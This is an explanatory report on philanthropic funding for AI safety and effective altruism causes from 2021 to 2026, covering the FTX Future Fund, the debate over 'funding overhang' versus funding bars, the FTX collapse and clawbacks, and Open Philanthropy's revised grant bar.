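Todd had started this discussion by calling for projects that could use more than $100 million a year, which EA Forum users called "megaprojects". The forum's *Megaprojects* page dates the call to a Twitter thread of August 5, 2021, and users were collecting ideas by the next day.

Megaprojects were hard to find in AI safety. *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* explained that charities can absorb huge sums more easily if their staff do something other than desk work. Most AI safety organizations consisted of desk workers. At $200,000 a person, $100 million a year would employ 500 people, and McAleese counted only about 400 in the whole field in 2022. A megaproject in AI safety would have had to bring in many outsiders or buy something other than labor. MacAskill mentioned paying for computing power at the most safety-conscious AI companies,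 which could have used up all the movement's money.

Funders also risked treating expense as an achievement. *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, from January 2022, pointed out that megaprojects are defined only by the resources they use, and that donors should care about what the projects accomplish.

The Future Fund's open call tested whether offering money would attract such projects, and the results disappointed the fund. Applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results. It named only one that clearly fit, the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to promising high school students. The fund had also hoped to attract founders from the technology industry, but most of the good applications came from people who already worked in its fields or belonged to the movement.

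This is only weak evidence that such founders did not exist. One commenter on the June update doubted that outsiders with full-time jobs could plan a new organization in three weeks. Another, who followed both the movement and Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed.

### Objections to free spending

Many members of the movement disliked what the money was doing to it. Nathan Young wrote *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* in March 2022, after several years of living on about $12,000 a year, and found it surreal that he could apply for five times as much. Others pointed to free flights to conferences, weekly restaurant dinners for student groups, and weekend retreats for students at rich universities. They worried that the movement would look wasteful and self-serving to outsiders, and would most put off the people who cared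 most about doing good.

MacAskill shared this worry and thought a bad reputation was among the greatest threats to the movement. But he believed that most of the offending cases were avoidable mistakes, such as flippant remarks about money or luxurious settings that brought no real benefit. He also thought frugality had kept out capable people who didn't want to live on rice and beans. One employer in the movement offered some evidence for this, reporting that more job candidates asked why the pay wasn't higher, given how important the work was, than asked why it was so high. MacAskill recommended visible restraint and praised Bankman-Fried, whose fraud had not yet been exposed, for driving a Toyota Corolla.

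A harsher complaint was that easy money would attract people who only pretended to share the movement's aims. An April 2022 post, quoted in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, described people online telling each other that they only had to fake an interest to get a grant, and online groups trading tips for passing selection processes. Its author later conceded that the evidence was hearsay and that the problem was not yet common. Another critic argued in May that such people could do damage far out of proportion to their numbers. If they only took half the money, the movement would be half as effective, but they would also hide information that might expose them and push honest people out, so their share would keep growing.

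The first commenter on MacAskill's post called this the most substantial danger of all and thought he had mostly left it out. The closest he came was to say that donors were watching for mediocre projects and would not renew many first grants. Refusing renewals works only if donors can tell which projects have failed. When a reader of the May critique asked which AI safety organizations had lost funding because of poor results, the replies included one name and a mention of others that were not public. It often takes years to learn whether AI safety research was useful, so renewal decisions were a weaker safeguard there than in malaria prevention, for example.

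Money could also distort the judgment of honest people. A student who gets a salary and free travel for running a group about the long-run future has little reason to look hard for flaws in the idea. One critic had met several organizers who were not convinced by it but went along with it for the money. MacAskill replied that people deferring too much to those thought to be clever was probably a bigger problem, and that regranting would help because someone with an unusual idea could now try many funders. But all the Future Fund's regrantors gave away the same few people's money, and the same small staff screened their choices.

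Nick Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, answered the charge that the fund was careless. Before a typical grant went out, a staff member checked it for legal, reputational and other risks, a second endorsed it, and someone else gave final approval. Outside experts often read applications too. He also said the fund had not funded much community building and was not the main source of the spending people were complaining about. Seven weeks later, the fund's June update listed effective altruism as its largest area by value, with 61 grants worth $34 million, which was $14 million more than AI received.

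One reader of Beckstead's post asked whether putting "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name was a mistake, since a scandal at the company could hurt the movement, but nobody from the fund replied.

### Why the fund rejected 96% of applicants

The Future Fund turned down more than 1,600 of its 1,700 open-call applicants while people close to the donors were saying that money was plentiful. MacAskill expected rejected applicants to feel disappointed or resentful after hearing so much about ambition. He said the bar was still very high because donors could spend the money on something else, such as cash transfers to poor people.

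A fund's rejection rate depends on who applies as much as on how much the fund can spend, so the rate alone is a poor guide to whether the fund is short of money. If the Future Fund had received 1,700 more applications unrelated to its aims, it would have made the same 69 grants and rejected 98% of applications. Its form was open to everyone and invited requests of any size, which encourages applications that are unlikely to succeed. The fund reported that a large majority of applications did not focus on its goals and that staff could reject them quickly.

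Other funds in the movement had much less money and were far less selective. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *September-December 2021* report, the fund accepted 78.5% of applications and granted $2.4 million in total. The rate was just under 71% in the four months before and after, and the managers thought the difference came mostly from an unusually large number of student groups among the applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another.

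Weak applications don't explain all of the Future Fund's rejections, though. Its first reviewers scored each application out of 10, and about 340 got at least 6, which meant they deserved fairly close consideration. The fund accepted about 61 of those (18%) and rejected the other 280 or so. It accepted only about eight of the applications that scored lower.

The fund did not reject them for lack of money. By the end of June it had granted $132 million, against a ceiling of $1 billion, and it expected to add about $25 million soon. By mid-June, about two and a half months into a six-month trial, regrantors had used less than a third of the $100 million or more set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, though some had spent their whole budgets and received more.

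Staff time was scarcer than money. Two people read every application, or about 50 readings for each grant made, and the open call took about twice as long as the fund had hoped. Staff spent much of that time debating borderline cases. They estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the same effort, and they had no plans for another open call in the following months. This fits Todd's view that the movement lacked people who could judge projects. It also means that a good application could fail because grantmakers had too little time for it, while the money to fund it went unspent.

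A fund can use its rejection rate to gauge its workload, and applicants can use it to roughly estimate their odds. The rate would be better evidence of how scarce money was if the same fund, with similar applicants, began rejecting projects it used to accept. The Future Fund ran one open call, so its rejection rate can't be compared with an earlier one.

Applicants also learned little from their rejections, because the fund gave almost none of them a reason. Beckstead said that replying properly to more than 1,600 people would have cut significantly into what the team could do that year. Commenters suggested letting reviewers pick a reason from a short list, which would have taken far less time. Without a reason, a rejected AI safety researcher couldn't tell whether the idea was bad, the topic was wrong, or the proposal was one of the 280 that came close.

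## Was "funding overhang" an accurate description?

Todd had doubts about the phrase within months of popularizing it. In the October 2021 talk published by 80,000 Hours, he said it made funding sound easy to get, just as his earlier claims about talent constraints had made jobs sound easy to get. By the next summer, markets had fallen and the overhang seemed to be gone. Todd published *Let's stop saying funding overhang* on July 10, 2022, four months before FTX failed. Cotton-Barratt published a defense of the term seven hours later.

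Todd objected that "overhang" implies a correct amount of money, which a field can fall short of or exceed. He thought no such amount existed, because each extra dollar always does some good, though a little less than the one before.

Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that 80,000 Hours tended to introduce a simple idea in a popular article and later tell people they had taken it too far, as it had with earning to give and talent gaps. Todd partly agreed, but doubted that anyone had taken the wrong career because of "funding overhang".

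### How to find a funding bar

Todd wanted people to talk about the funding bar instead. To find it, a funder ranks the available grants by the good they do per dollar and funds them in order, starting with the best, until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the bar.

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives illustrative figures for two charities, one that distributes bednets against malaria and one that researches new malaria treatments. It measures good in multiples of what a dollar does for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The table ranks the four possible grants.

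| Grant | Good per dollar | Total spent so far, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million for research | 2,000 | 10 |
| First $10 million for bednets | 1,100 | 20 |
| Second $10 million for bednets | 1,000 | 30 |
| Second $10 million for research | 500 | 40 |

A funder with $30 million pays for the top three grants, and the bar is 1,000. If the budget falls to $20 million, the bar rises by only 10%, and the bednet charity loses the full $10 million. If the budget grows to $40 million, the bar drops by half, because the only grant left is more money for research. The research charity may not be able to find a dozen more suitable specialists, whereas the bednet charity can expand to a place where malaria is only slightly less common.

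AI safety in 2022 was probably more like malaria research than bednets, because it also depended on scarce specialists. A funder who supported only the research charity would have a bar of 500 with $20 million and 2,000 with $10 million, so halving the budget would quadruple the bar.

Todd's ideal list covers every opportunity over the coming decades, because donors can save. The choice of period makes a big difference, as GiveWell's plans for 2021 show. According to GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021), it might raise $560 million that year, but it expected to find only $400 million of grants at least 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, plus $50 million of grants worth between 5 and 8 times cash. If GiveWell had spent everything at once, the last $110 million would have gone to cash transfers and its bar would have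 dropped to 1 times cash. It planned to save that money instead, because it expected to find grants worth at least 5 times cash in later years. Including those future grants, the bar was 5 times cash. GiveWell ended up saving substantially less because its projections of income and spending had been imprecise, according to GiveWell (2022).

*GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Devex, 2021) reported that some charities worried the decision sent the wrong message to donors who wanted to help that year.

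### How far the bar moved

Todd thought the bar was easiest to measure for GiveWell's recommended charities. His figures show a mild cycle, but GiveWell's own announcements show a larger one. All figures in this table are multiples of GiveWell's cash-transfer benchmark.

| Period | Todd's figure | GiveWell's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | 10 | |
| 2021 | 7 | 8, lowered to 5 late in the year |
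| Early 2022 | | About 6 |
| July 2022 | 8 | 10 |
| April 2023 | | 10 |
| 2025 | | 8 |
| 2026 | | 6 |

Five days before Todd's post, GiveWell had announced that it would likely raise its bar from 6 to 10, an increase of two-thirds, compared with one-seventh in Todd's figures. His figures are closer to the view at Open Philanthropy, where Berger and Favaloro guessed that GiveWell's marginal grant was about 20% more effective than a year earlier. Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell wrote in a comment that the bar's level had been somewhat arbitrary, since staff had tried to choose one at which grants would roughly match donations.

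GiveWell went from a surplus to a shortage in about six months without a fall in its yearly income. It expected to receive $500 million to $600 million in 2022, about as much as in 2021. In November 2021 it had forecast that it would have $870 million to grant in 2022, including the money it planned to save, but only $740 million of grants at least 5 times as cost-effective as giving cash. By July 2022 it expected to find up to $750 million of grants at least 6 times as cost-effective as giving cash, but its forecast of the money available had fallen by roughly $300 million, partly because Open Philanthropy cut its planned contribution from $500 million to $350 million.

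In April 2023, GiveWell's bar was still 10 times its benchmark, and it wanted to save in good years to avoid dramatic changes (GiveWell, 2023). GiveWell reported that it required at least 8 times the benchmark in 2025 and lowered the threshold to 6 in 2026 because it expected more donations. It estimated that the 2026 change might lead to about $90 million of extra grants that year. Over eleven years, its bar stayed between 5 and 10. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, halved its global health bar in a single step, from about 2,000 to 1,000, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

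Todd guessed that the longtermist bar, which matters more for AI safety, had moved much further, from perhaps 10 units in 2015 to 2 in 2021 and 3 by July 2022. These numbers deserve little weight by themselves, because Todd did not define the units and offered them as his "sense" of events. In his 2021 talk, he had said that the longtermist bar was harder to locate than the global health bar, and had loosely described funders as hoping for projects at least 10 times as effective as green energy research.

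By Todd's figures, a project that produced 2.5 units per dollar would have failed to get funding in 2015, succeeded in 2021, and failed again in July 2022. A project that produced 5 units would have cleared the bar easily in both 2021 and 2022. Todd thought a change by a factor of two rarely mattered to a decision, because estimates of impact were so uncertain, whereas a change by a factor of five or ten did. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a career, but a twofold change could decide whether a project near the bar got funded.

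### People and money as separate flows

Todd's post treats the field as a ranked list. Cotton-Barratt pictured it as a matching process instead. People arrive who are willing to do projects, money arrives from donors willing to pay for good ones, and some work happens when the two meet. In its simplest form,

people employed = the smaller of (qualified people) and (money ÷ cost per person).

Suppose 100 qualified people are available each year and each costs $100,000 to employ. With $6 million, donors can employ 60 of them, and another $1 million would let them employ ten more. If ten more qualified people became available instead, donors could still employ only 60, though some of the newcomers might replace weaker colleagues and improve the work. Cotton-Barratt called this a labor overhang, and thought many academic fields had one because so many people compete for each PhD place and professorship.

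With $15 million, donors can employ all 100 qualified people and have $5 million left over. Another $1 million would employ nobody else, while ten more qualified people would all get jobs without taking anyone else's. This is Cotton-Barratt's funding overhang. The boundary between the two conditions is $10 million, where more money abruptly stops helping now.

The formula is cruder than Cotton-Barratt's description. When people and money are roughly in balance, more of either helps. Extra money can attract people from elsewhere or pay for slightly weaker candidates, and extra people can push wages down so the same budget employs more of them. Even in an overhang, money can raise salaries a little. He accepted that there was a fairly large gray area between the extremes, but still thought there was "something binary" about whether money was holding back work.

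In July 2022 Cotton-Barratt wrote that longtermist work was firmly in a funding overhang and had been for about three years, although the bar had moved around a bit. He expected the overhang to last for a while but probably not indefinitely. He gave no figures, and his claim about the previous three years is hard to reconcile with other evidence on AI safety. Todd's tally for 2019 showed money and people roughly in balance, and in May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was asking another funder for more than $1 million to fill a gap. Cotton-Barratt's description probably fits established organizations that could reach the largest donors better than it fits researchers who applied to small funds.

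The formula also leaves out the work of matching money with applicants. The Future Fund was shorter of staff time than of money in 2022, so more grantmakers would have let it support much more work, but more money or applicants would not have.

### What an idle dollar is worth

In his comments on Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt separated the value of spending money now to get more work done now from money's all-things-considered value, which includes everything the donor might do with it later. He was happy for people to treat the immediate value as zero for some key longtermist work, but he strongly objected to treating the all-things-considered value as zero.

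GiveWell's 2021 decision shows how much the value of spending money immediately can differ from the value of saving it. Spending its last $110 million immediately would have done as much good as giving that amount in cash transfers, while saving it for grants five times as cost-effective would do as much good as $550 million in transfers. AI safety had no option like cash transfers that could absorb any amount of money with a known benefit per dollar, so the difference there could have been larger.

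Cotton-Barratt thought people should still give during an overhang. Donors can move surplus money to another area, and some parts of a field may be able to absorb a lot of money even while others cannot. A donor who funds something that a larger donor would have funded anyway leaves the larger donor with more money to save, and spares someone the effort of investigating the project. Sometimes a donor with local knowledge finds a good project that nobody else would have funded.

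He estimated very roughly that, all things considered, $1 million might avert 100 "nanodooms". A nanodoom is a one-in-a-billion chance of an existential catastrophe, so $1 million would lower the risk by one in ten million. At a constant rate, $1 billion would lower it by one in 10,000. He did not show how he reached the figure. It applied to money that was not closely correlated with the movement's other future funding, and he considered correlated money less valuable.

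Suppose there is an even chance that the field will be short of money in three years, and that a dollar will produce 8 units of good if it is and 2 if it isn't. A dollar held in cash will then produce 5 units on average. Now suppose the dollar is instead in shares of a company whose failure would cause the shortage, and the shares will be worth $2 if the company thrives and nothing if it fails. They are still worth $1 on average, but they will produce 4 units in the good case and none in the bad case, or 2 on average. By Todd's figures, the FTX founders may have held about 60% of the largest longtermist fortunes, which means much of the money that made the field look rich was more like the shares than the cash.

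Conversely, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that borrowing to give would make sense if money were very useful now and likely to be much less useful later. Coefficient Giving followed a milder version of this reasoning in July 2026, when it raised its spending on global health partly because it expected other donors to arrive. It warned that those donors' wealth depended on extremely volatile assets and might never materialize.

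In response to Cotton-Barratt, Todd edited his post to suggest "less funding constrained" as another replacement for the term. Cotton-Barratt worried that people would shorten that to "not funding constrained" and conclude that extra money did nothing, which was the misunderstanding Todd wanted to prevent. They wanted readers to believe much the same thing about donations but disagreed about which phrase was less misleading.

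### Who counts as qualified?

Max Clarke objected to Cotton-Barratt's model, arguing that the number of qualified people depends on where employers draw the line. The donors with $15 million in the earlier example can pay for 150 people. If 100 candidates clear a strict line, $5 million is left over. If the donors accept a looser line that 200 candidates clear, 50 of those people go without funding. With the same money and candidates, the field has a funding overhang under the strict standard and a labor overhang under the looser one.

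Cotton-Barratt accepted the point about quality but did not think it changed the concept. He added that whether people meet the hiring bar depends largely on how well they understand the field and whether they find the right role, as well as on innate ability. This weakens the objection only a little. Anyone who says a field has a funding overhang is also judging that people below the bar are not worth hiring with the spare money. Donors cannot simply lower the bar if those people would do no useful research or would take up too much of their managers' time. But if they would be nearly as good as the people above it, the overhang is partly the donors' own choice.

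The same disagreement recurred four years later. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving was short of people to investigate AI grants. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that many bright young people wanted such jobs and asked why nobody hired them. He also named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

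On hiring, lukeprog answered that generalist posts often suited recent graduates, but a team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. He declined to discuss the five organizations individually but gave general reasons why a good group might still lack money. Some groups wanted a wider range of funders. Others had useful plans that fell below Coefficient Giving's bar, had received a grant too recently for another review, or were waiting for someone with time to look at them.

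Todd's funding bar explains why plans that were useful but not useful enough went unfunded, but not why groups waiting for a review did, since those groups might have been well above the bar. Cotton-Barratt's matching process explains the second case if grantmakers' time counts as part of the process. An outsider who sees only a large pile of money and an unfunded group cannot tell whether the group fell below the bar or was still waiting for a review.

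### When the list runs out

Matt Boyd, commenting on Todd's post, described how New Zealand's drug-buying agency ranks medicines by their cost per year of healthy life and buys down the list until its budget is gone. He argued that the agency is short of money if worthwhile medicines remain unbought, and has an overhang if it has bought everything worthwhile and still has money left.

Todd asked what made a project worthwhile. A donor who has funded everything that produces 10 units of value per dollar can move on to projects that produce 1, then 0.1, then 0.01. He concluded that because any cutoff is arbitrary, an overhang in Boyd's sense could never exist. Boyd agreed in theory but said that in practice analysts have assessed only a small number of options. Once a funder has paid for all of those, it doesn't know what the next dollar would do, and it should pay for more analysis.

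GiveWell's experience supports Boyd on this. Its research team grew from 8 people in 2017 to 22 in 2021, but it still could not hire fast enough to keep up with donations. In 2022 it found at least $600 million of grants that were 8 or more times as cost-effective as giving cash, while Open Philanthropy had expected about $430 million. It found some by persuading charities to expand into neglected regions and others by studying programs it had not examined before. Much of the 2021 surplus therefore reflected how few grants GiveWell had investigated.

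AI safety is harder to investigate, because a funder often has to help create a project before anyone can assess it. lukeprog wrote that his team at Coefficient Giving knew of dozens of projects that ought to exist but had no good applicants. The team was spending more of its time identifying gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Money can produce more projects to fund, but it has to pay for grantmakers' time first. If Todd's guess is right, Boyd's point also explains why the longtermist bar could fall so quickly in 2021, since donors' wealth grew within months while new projects took years to develop.

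### Can both be right?

Most of what Todd and Cotton-Barratt said is compatible. The bar on Todd's list covers decades of opportunities, so it measures something close to Cotton-Barratt's all-things-considered value. A funding overhang is a claim about the immediate value, so a field can have a bar of 3 units in the same month that no qualified person is waiting for money.

The malaria research charity shows how this can happen. Its first $10 million does 2,000 units of good per dollar and its second does 500. If changes elsewhere in the funder's portfolio move the bar from 600 to 1,800, the charity receives the same grant and nobody loses a job, even though the value of money has tripled. If the bar moves above 2,000, the charity loses the whole grant. When a field's projects are bunched at high quality with a gap below them, funding will seem all-or-nothing to the people in it, as Cotton-Barratt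 described. Funding will change gradually, as Todd described, if the projects are spread evenly down the list.

So the disagreement is over how many AI safety projects were close to the bar in 2022. The Future Fund's scores are the closest thing to direct evidence, and they favor Todd's view. If there had been a wide gap below the bar, few rejected applications should have scored well, but about 280 scored at least 6 out of 10, and staff spent much of their time on borderline cases. However, reviewers gave these scores quickly, across all of the fund's areas, and the fund did not publish how the rejected AI projects compared with the accepted ones. A better test would be for a funder to score its last few AI grants and its best rejections by the same method, before it knew its budget for the next year.

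A cut in funding can also test whether there was an overhang. If donors had a surplus, a modest cut should reduce their savings first and eliminate jobs only once the surplus is gone. If projects were spread evenly, even a modest cut should end some of them. The cut in November 2022 is hard to interpret because FTX's failure took away both wealth that donors had planned to save and grants that people were already relying on, so jobs could have been lost even if Cotton-Barratt had been right. Organizations that had no FTX money are more informative, because what happened to them depended on how much the remaining donors had been holding back and how sharply those donors raised their bars for funding.

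## What did the FTX collapse take away, and how did the remaining funders respond?

Donors connected with effective altruism had lost a great deal of money before FTX failed. Technology shares fell in the first half of 2022, and in July Berger and Favaloro reported that Open Philanthropy's assets had shrunk by about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets lost almost half their value over the whole year.

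Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, more than in any earlier year and up from roughly $400 million in 2021. But it had aimed to double its grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025. It missed the 2022 goal and dropped the 2025 one.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, FTX's customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars because they doubted that the exchange could pay them. On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy along with Alameda Research, the hedge fund Bankman-Fried had founded, and dozens of related companies. The companies had misused customers' money, Fortune (2024) reported, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence. Earlier in 2022, Forbes and Bloomberg had estimated his fortune at $24 billion. After the collapse, nearly all of it was gone, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’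 mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022).

The Future Fund's team resigned the night before the bankruptcy filing. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to. Some grantees had signed leases, hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised grants.

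The collapse also hurt grantees outside AI safety. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had received a third of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations to report on pandemic preparedness, and learned that the rest was on hold. A Reuters investigation, summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), found that at least 20 researchers at top universities had won Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. Some never received the money, and others were trying to return it before a court could order them to.

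The largest single sum FTX put into AI safety was its investment in Anthropic, then a young AI company with a focus on safety. Anthropic had received $500 million from FTX before the collapse, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Researchers and nonprofits who depended on the Future Fund lost a source of new grants, and those with unspent grants no longer knew whether they could keep them.

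### Who had to give money back

US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim money it gave away before it failed and share it among its creditors, a process called a clawback. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it acted honestly and has already spent the money. A 1998 law protects some charitable donations, but it covers gifts from individuals rather than companies, and it doesn't apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors.

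Lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects the company's assets for its creditors, spent the next two years pursuing grantees. The outcomes varied widely.

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | All of it |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | About half |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through an intermediary | $625,000 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | All of it, less legal and administrative costs |

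The repayments in the table add up to about $31 million, roughly a sixth of the $190 million that FTX's foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated. The table is incomplete. For example, BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate's lawyers asked in October 2023 for a subpoena to investigate at least $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. That was more than the $5.2 million Open Philanthropy had given the center in November 2022.

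ARC, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap, so ARC set the money aside until it could return it. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would never have started without FTX.

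Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It had spent almost all of its FTX grants by the time FTX went bankrupt. Its head, Oliver Habryka, offered the estate a large share of Lightcone's remaining assets and cash. The estate's lawyers rejected the offer and sued. Their claim included a $1 million property deposit that Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. He asked Open Philanthropy for money to settle, and it declined. Lightcone eventually returned about half its FTX funding and spent another 15% on legal fees.

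A commenter who discussed the case with Habryka was reluctant to make the law more lenient toward charities. The commenter argued that a charity that has spent a donation has at least got some good out of it, while the people whose money paid for it have got nothing. In October 2024 FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider if that happened, but Effective Ventures and GiveWell had already settled before the approval.

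Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Its American arm repaid the FTX estate $22.5 million, and its British arm repaid $4.2 million. In return, the estate dropped its claim to a further $2.7 million that the American arm had received in 2018 and 2019. Effective Ventures also announced in *EV updates* that its projects would become independent organizations, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping them in one legal entity.

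People who received small grants through Effective Ventures had some protection in practice. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* noted that, according to the settlement papers, suing many small recipients would cost more than it was worth. A researcher with a $20,000 grant had much less to fear than an organization with $4 million, though nobody could have been sure of that in November 2022.

The clawbacks also used up money from donors who had nothing to do with the fraud. Jaan Tallinn and an affiliated organization advanced Lightcone $1.7 million for its settlement. In exchange, Tallinn planned to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, as Lightcone explained in a later fundraising appeal. Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million.

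### How much wealth disappeared

According to two rough tallies from November 2022, the movement's committed wealth had fallen by 70% or 55% since Todd's July 2021 estimate. Almost all of the difference comes from how they value the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna.

The 70% figure relied on Forbes, which put Moskovitz's wealth at $5.8 billion. Open Philanthropy's staff considered such public estimates much too low, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz then said publicly that Bloomberg's figure of $11.3 billion was about right with roughly $3 billion of foundation assets added, which reduced the estimated fall to about 55%. The table shows both versions, reconstructed from Todd's categories using his assumption that 90% of the Moskovitz fortune would go to the movement's causes.

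| Source, $ billion | July 2021 | November 2022, using Forbes | November 2022, using Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone else | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 46.1 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

Both tallies still included about $2 billion for the FTX founders. Without that money, the Bloomberg total is $19 billion, a loss of 59%. FTX accounts for about three-fifths of that loss, and the decline in the Moskovitz fortune accounts for most of the rest. The last row of donors is less certain than it looks because it repeats the 2021 figure.

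Wealth intended for longtermist causes, the part that mattered most to AI safety, fell much further, by about 77%. It went from nearly $28 billion in 2021, from Open Philanthropy and the FTX founders, to about $6.4 billion, which is half of Open Philanthropy's $12.9 billion.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but as the exchange was failing, its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced a pause on most new longtermist funding commitments. The pause covered AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy expected no immediate change in its global health work, because FTX's foundation had concentrated on longtermist causes.

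Karnofsky gave several reasons why the funding bar had to rise. FTX's grantees would now come to Open Philanthropy, giving it more good projects to choose from, and its own assets had fallen. Even without the collapse, the growth of the longtermist community and of Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on it would have raised the bar.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises, protected its main grantees from serious disruption and continued to make urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard, especially small ones. It still accepted applications but mostly stopped assessing them. Karnofsky expected that many applicants would wait about a month and then get their money within three months.

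He promised FTX's grantees only that Open Philanthropy would consider them alongside everyone else, though it later opened a program for those who had lost money. Some commenters thought Open Philanthropy should do more. One suggested that it ask the Future Fund's former team for its favorite grants and start with those, since the team had already done much of the work of judging the projects. Another answered that FTX's approval did not make a project worth funding, and that weaker projects should get about three months of funding to wind down.

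A commenter also argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend much more. If a funder rejects projects worth 4 units of good per dollar this year and expects to fund projects worth 3 next year, it should spend some of next year's money now. This argument works only if the shortage is temporary. A large unexpected loss should still raise the bar for funding, because the funder has less to spend in every year. Karnofsky expected good longtermist projects to multiply faster than Open Philanthropy's capital over the next few years, which would raise the bar, and a funder who expects that should save money for later.

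### Ranking 18 months of grants

The pause ended around the end of December 2022, and Karnofsky explained the new funding bar a month later in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Each team leader ranked their team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, mostly deferring to the team leaders. The list also included some grants by FTX's funders.

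Open Philanthropy ranked grants by asking which it would choose if it could make only one of two. Staff relied on rough estimates of impact and on their own intuitions. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, since the first $1 million given to a project could rank well above the next $1 million.

Karnofsky then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared how much Open Philanthropy would have spent if it had stopped at each tier. He and his colleagues decided to fund everything at least as good as the weakest tier 4 grants. They would fund tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate and did not commit Open Philanthropy to years of further support.

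About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy itself had granted to longtermist work over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar. He said this did not make the other 45% bad grants.

Todd and Cotton-Barratt had disagreed about how many projects were close to the bar. Tier 5 alone contained about 30% of the money, which suggests that a modest change in the bar could affect a lot of work, as Todd had supposed. This evidence is rough because staff did the ranking quickly, outsiders don't know how wide the tiers were, and the published percentages combine AI safety with pandemics and community building.

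Karnofsky did not publish the list, and he described the bar to his staff by pointing to specific past grants. A commenter from an organization that helps people found charities said that uncertainty about the bar made the organization hesitant to start groups that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist money. Others feared that readers would take a published tier as a judgment of the whole organization, when it described only one grant. Several grantees offered to make their own tiers public anyway.

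### The budget behind the bar

To decide how far down the list it could afford to go, Open Philanthropy needed a yearly budget. Karnofsky asked how much it could spend each year if the money set aside for longtermist work were to run out after 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns a steady return r, the share of the starting amount that can go out each year for n years is

yearly share = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

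With a 5% return after inflation, a funder could spend about 8% of its starting assets each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. Spending a bit under 5% a year would never exhaust the money.

Suppose a foundation starts with $1 billion and earns $50 million on its investments in the first year. A plan to spend the money over 20 years would spend $80 million that year, $30 million of it from capital. A 50-year plan would spend $55 million, $5 million of it from capital. The 50-year plan makes the money last two and a half times as long but reduces the yearly budget by only about a third, because investment returns cover most of the early spending. Karnofsky could therefore set a budget without deciding exactly how long the money should last.

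He assumed conservatively that longtermist work, which had received about 30% of Open Philanthropy's money through 2022, would receive 30% to 50% of it in the future. Based on Bloomberg's estimate of $12.9 billion, that share would be $3.9 billion to $6.4 billion, which could support about $310 million to $515 million a year for 20 years. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies that it was spending about $155 million to $260 million a year. Thirty percent of the $650 million it granted in 2022 is $195 million, which is within that range.

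He called the exercise "very messy" and said that, in theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant. He had seen several attempts, but none gave results he trusted enough to act on. Open Philanthropy therefore chose a comfortable rate of spending first, then set its bar for grants to match.

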